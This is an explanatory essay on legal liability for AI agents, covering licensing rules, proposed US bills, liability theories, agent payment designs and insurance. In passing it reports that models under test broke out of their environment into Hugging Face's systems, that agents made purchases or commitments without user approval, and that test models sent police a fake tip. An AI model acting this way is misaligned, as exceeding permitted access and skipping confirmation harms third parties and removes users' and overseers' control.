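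OpenAI changed the wording again on 20 November 2026. Its *Usage policies* (2026) now prohibit customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule seems aimed at businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and a person who asks about their own lawsuit no longer clearly violates it. A start-up could therefore break the policy by selling the kind of advice that ChatGPT gives users directly.

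The same policy bars customers from automating high-stakes legal steps, including "submissions", without human review. Dela Torre would probably have complied, since she filed the papers herself, but she would have broken the rule if she had let an agent file them without her review. OpenAI's contractual limit thus applies at the last step, although Nippon Life says the harm started earlier, when ChatGPT encouraged her to distrust her lawyer.

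### Who goes without a lawyer

Many people with legal problems have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Pierga reports that people without lawyers filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings. Without ChatGPT, people who have no lawyer would often have to use a form book or give up.

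Bar associations and other defenders of licensing answer that people who can't afford a lawyer are also the least able to recognise bad advice. The Illinois Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 1841, when it wrote of protecting litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Defenders can also point to the cost to opponents, such as Nippon Life's legal bill. Lawyers have a financial interest in this argument, and Kalish places the growth of the licensing laws in a period when corporations had begun to compete with lawyers. This interest is a reason to ask for evidence of harm, though the harm may still be real.

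Utah has tried to collect such evidence. In August 2020 its Supreme Court opened a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which approved businesses may offer legal services that the usual rules forbid. (It is separate from the state AI office that approved Doctronic.) The court's regulators sort applicants by risk and place software that works without a lawyer in the highest category. Companies must report data on their services and on complaints. The sandbox's reports have shown roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. This is encouraging, but the count may miss harm to customers who never learn that bad advice lost them a good claim, and to opponents like Nippon Life, who are not customers.

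States could also loosen the rules for everyone. In 1999 a federal judge banned the program Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas, and within months the legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A similar statute in Illinois would give OpenAI most of what it wants there and require only a disclaimer. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that New York legislators have considered the opposite approach, a bill that would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

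Courts have started to offer narrower tools. The federal court for northern New York has a chatbot that guides people through its procedures, and Alaska's courts have worked with the company LawDroid on another. A court can limit such a chatbot to the court's own rules and check the answers in advance. A chatbot like this could have explained to Dela Torre what a permanent dismissal means, though her lawyer had already told her.

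## The Hugging Face intrusion and proposals to change who pays

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. No user had asked for the intrusion and no reviewer had approved it, whereas Nippon Life could trace its legal bill to a person who asked ChatGPT for court papers and then filed them. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it could not reduce its share of the damages by blaming a customer, a professional or another business. A jury could reduce that share only if Hugging Face had been careless about its own security.

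Deciding who pays can still be difficult, because liability under the laws that might apply depends on what a person intended, what a company sold or which precaution it skipped. An AI agent can do harm without any of these being clear.

### Hacking that nobody intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Amazon used against Perplexity, covers people and companies that intentionally access a computer without authorisation. There is no user to treat as the visitor here, so OpenAI is the obvious defendant, but its intent is hard to prove. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time what made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI directed or suggested the break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not turn to a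 CFAA charge under the current statute. A civil suit would face the same difficulty.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the incident would "read like a criminal indictment" if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". American courts usually attribute an employee's intent to the company. If software takes the same actions and causes the same loss, there may be no intent to attribute.

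Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks companies can no longer use this excuse. AI companies have now disclosed several such break-ins, so they know what their agents can do, and Kajunju would treat the next one as at least "knowing". That is a good reason to blame the company, but knowing that an agent may one day break into a computer is closer to recklessness than to intending a particular intrusion. The rule of lenity, which helped Perplexity, would also favour the developer if a court found the statute ambiguous.

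### Negligence and product liability

Negligence doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as better isolating the test environment, and that the failure caused Hugging Face's loss. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the agents as "improperly sandboxed", meaning not isolated well enough from outside systems. If a jury agreed, Hugging Face would have a fairly strong claim. But many American courts restrict negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, as the cost of investigating a break-in often is.

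Even if courts relaxed that restriction, a developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing under negligence law if its agent escaped anyway and harmed someone, and the victim would bear the loss. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will harm third parties.

Product liability fits this incident poorly because it mainly covers products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was still testing these models. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists a developer's internal use of its own model as one of the limits on product liability. Hugging Face could not claim under Europe's new directive either, because only individuals can. California's AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the models acted autonomously, but Hugging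 Face would still have to prove the rest of its case.

A developer may therefore face little risk under product law until it releases a model. This cutoff is odd, because a model under test may have fewer restrictions than the released version.

### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which challenged DoNotPay's advertising, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has generally opposed using that power on AI before anyone has shown harm. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. The agency cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025.

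Ferguson took a firmer line after the Hugging Face incident. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised companies for describing agents in human terms to avoid liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. His positions are compatible, since Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, while OpenAI was running its own models. But the tool comparison fits cases where someone gives the harmful instruction, and nobody at OpenAI gave one.

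By the end of September, the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

The FTC's powers would do little for Hugging Face directly. Victims can't sue under the FTC Act, and the agency usually needs an earlier order or a specific rule before it can fine a company. To call a practice unfair, it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, but a break-in at a business may affect consumers only indirectly.

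The FTC can also hold companies to their promises. At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", and Zweifel-Keegan expects the agency to watch whether they keep them. That gives companies a reason to keep their current commitments but promise less in future.

Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" may affect design more. Zweifel-Keegan infers from it that businesses will need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. A company can keep these logs without making its product less autonomous, and they could help victims as well as regulators.

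### A preference for lawsuits over new rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", quoted in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

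Taken literally, Bessent's principle is strict liability, which current law imposes on AI developers only in limited circumstances. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for what agents do, and that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that nobody might be liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted, Stanciuc reports. If Weil is right, the administration is relying on lawsuits that victims would often lose.

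### Why software can cost a company less than an employee

Under vicarious liability, the victim of an employee's mistake can hold the employer liable by proving that the employee was careless, without proving that the employer hired, trained or supervised the employee badly. If software makes the same mistake, the victim must usually prove that the software was defective or that the company itself was careless. An autonomous system can therefore be cheaper for the company than a worker, even when it does more harm.

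Suppose a company tells builders where underground gas pipes run (all the figures are invented). An employee costs $20 per site and carelessly misreads the map at 1% of sites. Software costs $1 per site and makes a mistake at 2%. Each mistake causes $5,000 of damage to a neighbour's house. Neighbours can always prove the employee's carelessness, but when the software makes the mistake, they can prove a defect or the company's own carelessness only 30% of the time.

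| Who reads the map (invented figures) | Running cost | Expected damage | Company pays | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $20 | $50 | $70 | $70 |
| Software, under the usual rules | $1 | $100 | $31 | $101 |
| Software, if the company pays as an employer would | $1 | $100 | $101 | $101 |

The company saves $39 per site by switching to the software, but the neighbours lose an extra $70. If it had to pay for the software's mistakes as it does for the employee's, it would keep the employee. The software is the better choice overall only if its error rate is below about 1.4%, but under the usual rules the company prefers it at any rate below 4.6%.

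The difference disappears in several situations covered by other law. Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's promise as it would have been for an employee's, and an employer that uses software to reject applicants is still subject to discrimination law. The difference also narrows when the company's own carelessness is easy to prove, for example if it ignored repeated warnings about the software. Employers don't pay for every human mistake either. The neighbour may get nothing if an employee misreads a map that any careful person would have misread.

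The same difference affects whether a company keeps its own staff as reviewers. In the first section's example, careful review by the company's own employee cost it $6 a task, and full automation cost $10 because the company paid for every error. If victims could recover only half their losses when software acts alone, full automation would cost the company $5, so removing the reviewer would save it $1 a task. The law can encourage a company to add an outside reviewer, who shares the blame, and discourage it from keeping an employee whose negligence it must pay for.

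### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Six days later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Legal scholars have suggested other ways to assign the loss, and the approaches reward different designs.

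| Proposal | Who would pay | What triggers liability | Design it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developer or operator | Hacking, after missing safeguards or knowing use of a reckless agent | Agents with strict limits on hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm by its agent, even if the developer took care | The least harmful design, or tools if the rule covers only agents |
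| Employer-style liability | Business that runs the agent | Conduct that would be careless in an employee | Whichever is safer, worker or software |
| Rules based on interaction | User, developer or both | Depends on who planned the harmful step | Agents that confirm major changes of plan |
| Kolt's agency-law approach | Depends on the liability rules adopted | No single trigger | Agents that others can identify and monitor |

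The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the CFAA to deal with the missing intent. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known its agent could hack and failed to set up reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said executives might go to prison.

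Under this bill, a prosecutor in a case like Hugging Face's would no longer need to find an employee who intended the break-in, and the parties would argue about safeguards instead. The "should have known" standard would also remove one reason to avoid testing, since a developer could not escape liability by choosing not to learn what its agents can do.

But the bill could make it a crime to omit something when the omission resembles ordinary negligence. A cautious developer might stop selling agents to security firms, which hack their clients' systems to find weaknesses. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the agent that committed Heyneman to a sponsorship in Davos, or to one that published a personal attack without breaking into anything. Where it applies, it rewards a developer for restricting what an agent can do, whether or not a person approves each step.

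Trahan's draft is much broader. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face would then have to prove that OpenAI's models caused its loss, but would not have to identify a precaution that OpenAI had missed.

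American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. Strict liability would affect how much a company uses its agents as well as how carefully it builds them. Suppose an agent's task is worth $3 to the company but causes an average of $5 in harm to strangers, even after the company takes every reasonable precaution. The company would owe nothing under negligence law and would keep running the agent, but strict liability would make it pay for the harm, so it would stop or wait for a safer version.

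A strict rule that applied only to agents would create another regulatory threshold, which developers could avoid by adding an approval button. The earlier examples suggest that many users would click the button without checking. Trahan's draft would work better if a court could still treat a product as an agent when the approval was nominal.

Neither proposal had made any reported progress by early December. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the Hawley-Murphy bill as introduced. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first. Trahan released her proposal as a "discussion draft", according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service, so she would have to introduce it before the House could vote.

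Another Senate bill, the RISE Act of 2025, would push companies the opposite way. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would make developers immune from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product for a client. The immunity would apply only if the developer published the product's known limitations and did not act recklessly. This would favour tool-like systems sold to professionals, and the disclosures might help a careful professional. But a developer with immunity would no longer lose money in court when the professional approved output without reading it. In the first section's example, nominal review would then cost the company only 50 cents a task, compared with $4 for careful review.

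### Treating software like an employee

Employer-style liability would address the difference between workers and software most directly. A court would hold the business running an agent liable if the agent's conduct would have been careless in an employee. Businesses could still automate when software was cheaper or safer, but they would no longer benefit from victims' difficulty in proving a defect. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would be the employer. It could argue that its models had departed from their assigned work (a "frolic" in employment law), though employers often remain liable when an employee breaks the rules to finish an assigned task.

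Courts would need a new standard of care to apply this rule. Ramakrishnan calls this the "baseline problem" of artificial negligence. Courts compare an employee with a reasonable person, but software makes different mistakes from people. A map-reading program might almost never confuse two similar streets but occasionally place a pipe on the wrong side of town. If courts excused only the mistakes that a reasonable person might make, the company would pay only for the program's other mistakes, even if the excused ones were cheaper to prevent.

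The rule also puts the cost on the deployer, which may be a small business that can't inspect the model or pay a large claim. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has published model legislation that would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with shares based on their contributions to the harm. Developers would then have less to gain from a careless reviewer at another company, but they might be reluctant to supply small businesses that couldn't pay their share.

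### Looking at who planned the harmful step

Yao would vary the liability rule with how the person and the AI interact, because under a single rule the same party might pay whether the user, the developer or the software chose the harmful step. If a person uses AI as a pure tool, ordinary law on defects and warnings would apply. When a person sets a goal and the AI plans how to reach it, courts would borrow from independent contractor law, where liability depends on who controlled the work. When the AI recommends a step and the person carries it out, courts would draw on the law of malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. If the system changes its own goals without checking with anyone, the developer would be strictly liable.

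Yao would also require developers to build a "Reasonable Agent" that checks the limits on its task, states how reliable its information is, confirms its plans as it works and keeps a log. Under this rule, the Davos agent could have contacted dozens of people without interrupting Heyneman, but would have had to ask before promising any money. This seems a better safeguard than asking for approval at every step, because a user is more likely to read two requests a day than two hundred.

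The developer could still abuse the confirmation step. If a vague message such as "I'll take care of the arrangements" counted as the user's agreement, the developer could avoid strict liability by claiming a shared plan. Courts would have to look at what the user understood as well as whether the log contains an approval. The developer also often owns the log, so the other side has a reason to distrust it.

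Yao's approach probably leads to strict liability in the Hugging Face case, because no user had agreed to the intrusion. The approach adds less in such a case than in a dispute between a user and a developer, because Hugging Face was not a party to the interaction.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law and economics to identify what can go wrong when a principal delegates work to an agent. The agent may know more than the principal, have wide discretion and serve someone else's interests. Principals usually respond by offering incentives, monitoring the agent or punishing misconduct, but Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes fast, opaque decisions. Kolt wants new technical and legal systems that make AI agents visible to outsiders and hold the people and companies behind them liable.

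This approach favours agents with identifiers, activity records and outside monitoring. It gives less guidance on how to divide a particular loss, so a legislature would still have to choose a liability rule. A victim can't use any of these rules, though, without knowing whose agent caused the harm. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, but a smaller operator might not have.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identification to mean connecting an AI's actions to a human. They think it will not be enough once agents act for long periods without supervision, and they propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that humans own and AI systems run. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so that a victim could trace the action to the A-corp's human owners. Since the AI systems would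 need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve their goals, the possibility of the A-corp having to pay damages would give them a reason to obey the law.

This proposal would favour highly agent-like systems, because the AI managing the A-corp could make most decisions itself. It relies on AI systems responding to the loss of resources much as companies respond to losing money. It could also leave victims with little compensation if an A-corp owned few assets, although Arbel and colleagues would allow claims against owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill instead denies AI systems legal personhood and places responsibility on the companies behind them.

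### Objections to changing the law

Some scholars doubt that AI requires much new liability law. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that tort rules are flexible enough to deal with AI, though some may need adjusting, and rejects the idea of AI systems as independent agents without principals. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticises scholars who assume that AI's opacity and unpredictability make existing rules inadequate, calling this technological exceptionalism. Courts already deal every day with human decisions, which are also imperfect and hard to explain.

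This objection has some force in the Hugging Face incident. A judge could decide whether OpenAI had isolated dangerous software properly without a new theory of AI. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the Senate that state tort law and the FTC's powers could help hold companies accountable. But he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, so he evidently did not think those laws were enough.

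The objection is weaker when the developer took reasonable care, because even a flexible negligence rule generally doesn't hold a careful developer liable. Such a rule also does little about the law's different treatment of workers and software if courts continue to treat a program as an instrument. Judges could fill these gaps case by case, but each ruling takes years and may bind only one state, and companies are deciding now what to build.

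Others fear that more liability would slow the industry. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing emphasised competition with China. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, has argued that AI norms are too new for existing tort law and that different rules in each state would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules could leave a regulatory vacuum. A single federal liability rule would avoid fifty different standards, but small developers could still struggle to afford strict liability.

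Even strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster it couldn't pay for, such as one that does $100 billion in damage when the company has only $1 billion in assets and insurance. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that existing tort law does not deter such harms adequately, but thinks courts could adjust it. Weil has elsewhere proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. A break-in by models being tested might be such a case, because the company can still pay and the larger disaster hasn't happened yet.

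Lawsuits also depend on someone finding out what happened. According to 葉, Ohm told senators that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or hostile groups use them. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. Eastland reports that the force did not say what would happen to companies that refused. California's SB 53 does require developers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents. Without such a requirement, raising the damages for break-ins would also give companies more reason to hide them.

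## How companies design, contract and insure around liability

Congress has not passed any of these proposals, so companies that sell AI agents still work under the older rules. They can have users approve what the agent does, write contracts that make customers bear losses, and insure against some of the remaining losses. Meta and OpenAI began selling personal agents in September 2026, and both rely heavily on user approval.

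### What Dots and Muse do without asking

Meta's agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine with its own browser. It can book, buy and negotiate for its user, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). OpenAI calls its agents dots. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026).

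When the user is away, a dot looks through the connected apps with read-only tools, so it can notice problems but can't change anything. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. OpenAI has in effect made the product tool-like for unrequested work and more agent-like for work that someone has requested.

| | Dots | Muse |
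|---|---|---|
| While the user is away | Reads connected apps and continues assigned projects | Continues assigned tasks, such as comparing products |
| Purchases | Approval and a security check for each one made with ChatGPT Wallet | Separate approval for each one |
| Other actions | User chooses what the dot may do on its own | Proceeds once the user authorises the task |
| Automatic safeguard | A separate check before the dot acts | Sentinel, a second agent that looks for unapproved actions |

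The entries for Dots come partly from OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes Sentinel. Meta's approval rule applies even if the user has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

These rules protect users at checkout, but an agent can also commit its user to a deal in a message. Heyneman's agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship during a negotiation, before any payment page appeared. American law allows software to form a contract that no person has reviewed, so an agent could accept a price and ask for approval only when the bill arrives. A rule that the agent must ask before it promises anything would be at least as useful as a rule about payments.

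Software can also skip a confirmation step. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's first agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31 without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying. In July 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the next version, ChatGPT agent, was also trained to ask before purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. A model trained this way will usually ask, but it can still buy something without asking.

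### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's current payment system has a firmer control. The company launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was at first only for American subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in the United States on 2 December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describe a purchase in much the same way:

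1. The user adds a card once.
2. The dot prepares an order on a seller's website.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy.
5. The payment network generates a token, a stand-in for the card that has a different number, expiry date and security code.
6. The dot pays with the token, and the network charges the real card.

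The network issues the token only after the approval, so a dot that skips the fourth step has no token to pay with. This would have prevented the purchase of Fowler's eggs. The protection may not cover every purchase, though. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. If a shop already has the customer's card on file, a dot might be able to order without Wallet, and the user would depend on OpenAI's other checks.

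The shop remains the seller. It sets the price and handles delivery, returns and customer service, and OpenAI takes no cut of the purchase for now. This arrangement keeps OpenAI out of most ordinary disputes, unlike Perplexity when it bought goods through its own Amazon accounts.

Users also keep their card's existing protections, but these fit human mistakes and thefts better than bad choices by software. Federal rules cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Use is unauthorised only if it is by another *person* who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. A dot is not a person, and its user has deliberately given it a way to pay, so the user would have a weak claim that a purchase was unauthorised. The claim would be even weaker if the user had approved the order with a fingerprint.

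| What went wrong (US credit card) | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses the card | Bank or shop; the cardholder owes at most $50 |
| The goods never arrive or are defective | Shop |
| The dot chooses badly and the user approves the order | User, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The dot exceeds a spending limit that the user set in advance | Unsettled, though a record of the limit would help the user |
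| The dot stays within the limit but buys the wrong thing | Unsettled; the user, if nobody agrees to a refund |

According to Beeble, a company blog, Visa applies its standard dispute rules to purchases by AI agents and treats the agent as an extension of the cardholder. This is consistent with agency law, which treats programs as instruments. But it also means that the agent's mistakes count as the cardholder's own.

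### Approving the instruction instead of the purchase

The last two rows of the table will matter more if OpenAI carries out its plans. It expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). The user would approve those purchases in advance.

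In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) welcomes the change, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". But Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, thinks payment systems aren't ready for it. In one example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, so there was no fraud and no seller broke a promise.

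Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, would provide better evidence for such a dispute. It records the user's wishes in "mandates", digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any alteration. Users sign the final basket if they are present. Otherwise, they sign an instruction beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent buys when it finds a match. If the agent paid $700 under a $500 mandate, the mandate would show that the user had not agreed to the purchase. The mandate wouldn't help the family, because their agent stayed within its budget.

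Wagman proposes that mandates state what the user cares about, for example "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The loss would then fall on whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake, and the parties would agree on this allocation in advance. For the flights, the easiest precaution was probably for the agent to ask one question about the dates, which suggests that the company providing the agent should bear the loss. If the user's instruction was vague, the user might bear it instead.

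The card industry has used this approach before. In October 2015 the American card networks moved the cost of certain counterfeit fraud to whichever party, bank or shop, had not adopted chip cards. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen 76% at shops that had upgraded, although criminals moved much of their effort online. This is good evidence that reassigning a loss can change technology quickly, even without a new statute. The rule worked partly because the networks had contracts with everyone involved and could impose it. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing standards for agents will do the same, because each would prefer the loss to fall on somebody else.

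### What the terms leave with customers

In its current usage policies, OpenAI says it holds people "accountable for inappropriate use of our services" and that its rules do not replace legal or professional duties. Its general terms of use deal with mistakes. In the December 2024 version, OpenAI told users to check output before relying on it and limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit would be $240, less than 1% of the $31,000 sponsorship in Davos.

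Courts don't always enforce such limits. Europe's new product liability directive overrides some of them, but not limits on claims for wasted money, the loss a shopping agent is most likely to cause. The 2024 terms also required business customers to indemnify OpenAI, which meant covering its costs if their use of the service led someone else to sue. If a customer sued over a chatbot on a bakery's website, the bakery could have to pay for OpenAI's lawyers as well as its own.

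Developers also make some promises to customers, mostly about copyright. Since 2023, Microsoft has offered to defend commercial customers who are sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided they used the product's content filters. This condition gives customers a reason to keep the filters on. A developer could offer a similar indemnity for agents that covers mistaken payments only if the customer had required approval for payments above a set amount.

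### What insurers exclude

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance. It covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes all of these claims if they arise out of generative AI, while form CG 40 48 excludes only those for personal and advertising injury.

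ISO defines generative AI by its ability to create content or responses, such as text or code. A chatbot and an agent that run on the same language model both fit that definition, so the broad exclusion gives a business no reason to prefer the tool-like version. The narrow exclusion, form CG 40 48, may even favour agents. Suppose a garden centre's chatbot falsely calls a supplier a fraud, and its purchasing agent orders the wrong chemical, which damages a neighbour's greenhouse. Under the narrow exclusion, the garden centre would lose its cover for the chatbot's false statement but keep it for the damage to the greenhouse.

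General liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses, such as a client's loss from bad advice. Businesses insure against those losses with professional liability policies. For these policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion that applies to claims based on almost any use of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Insurers worry especially about one faulty model causing thousands of claims at once, because they normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times.

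### What new AI policies reward

Smaller firms have started selling the cover that these exclusions remove. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London in April 2025. The policies pay when a customer's AI performs worse than it did in Armilla's assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% at the assessment to 85%, the policy could cover a resulting lawsuit, but it might not cover an ordinary mistake made while accuracy was still 95%. Such policies reward companies for testing and monitoring their AI, whether or not a person approves each answer.

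Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties its insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1. To be certified, a company has to limit which systems its agent can reach, block unsafe uses of other software, log what the agent does and flag high-risk output for human review. Most of these conditions favour an agent with narrow permissions over one that asks about everything. Cyber insurers have changed their customers' practices in a similar way. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many refused to cover companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login.

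It is less clear that insurers will encourage careful review. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, and human approval can lower that amount without preventing any harm. In the first section's invented example, the company's expected liability was $10 a task under full automation, $3 under nominal review and 60 cents under careful review. If premiums match those figures, careful review saves $2.40 a task in premiums compared with nominal review but costs $3.50 more to carry out, so the company would still choose nominal review. An insurer that only asked whether a person approves each action would make the problem worse by giving both kinds of review the same discount.

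Insurers could avoid this by measuring how many errors reviewers catch. They might ask how often staff reject the software's proposals, or add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue. If reviewers approved nine out of ten of those, the insurer would have good reason to charge nearly as much as for full automation, at least if it expected courts to notice that reviewers missed so many errors.

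### Controls that don't depend on the agent

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that modern software already addresses some of agency law's problems in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's control of a human agent. A token that doesn't exist until the user approves is a good example. Desai and Riedl point to application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another, and to the internet's division into clients that send requests and servers that accept or refuse them. An employee who exceeds a $500 limit may owe damages later, but a server can refuse a $501 order immediately, whether or not the threat of a lawsuit would deter the agent.

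Such controls also help the other side of a transaction. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI, in its guidance for businesses, asks websites to support Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. A shop can then tell a genuine dot from a fraudulent program, which partly provides the disclosure that Amazon wanted from Perplexity. But the shop can also use the signature to block dots. United Airlines announced in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Constantin reports that Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking agents too. A developer that identifies its agents honestly may therefore lose access to some of the places where customers most want to use them.

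APIs are much less useful when a request is valid but unwise. An airline's server has no way to detect that a customer has booked the wrong weekend. Desai and Riedl expect that training models to follow human values would help somewhat, as would software that explains a planned action early enough for the user to stop it. They also discuss a business owner who used AI for customer service and sales. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing it to prevent more errors. He did this without a lawsuit, though the ruling against Air Canada would encourage roughly the same behaviour.

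Desai and Riedl find a more serious gap in loyalty. A human agent must put the principal's interests first, and computer science has no equivalent of that duty. An AI booking agent could respect every spending limit while steering its user to whichever hotel paid the developer most. Wagman raises the same problem and would require companies to disclose paid influence and let outsiders check whose interests an agent serves. Law seems better suited than code to enforcing loyalty, because the developer who writes the code would also collect the payments.

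### Whether liability explains these designs

Companies seldom give legal reasons for their safeguards.

| Design choice | Reason the company gives |
|---|---|
| Approval for every Wallet purchase | Secure payments |
| Card number hidden from the dot | Security |
| Separate check before a dot acts | Safety, and keeping decisions with the user |
| Muse's private virtual machine | Security and privacy |
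| Selling Dots only to Pro subscribers at first | Computing cost, and learning how people use them |

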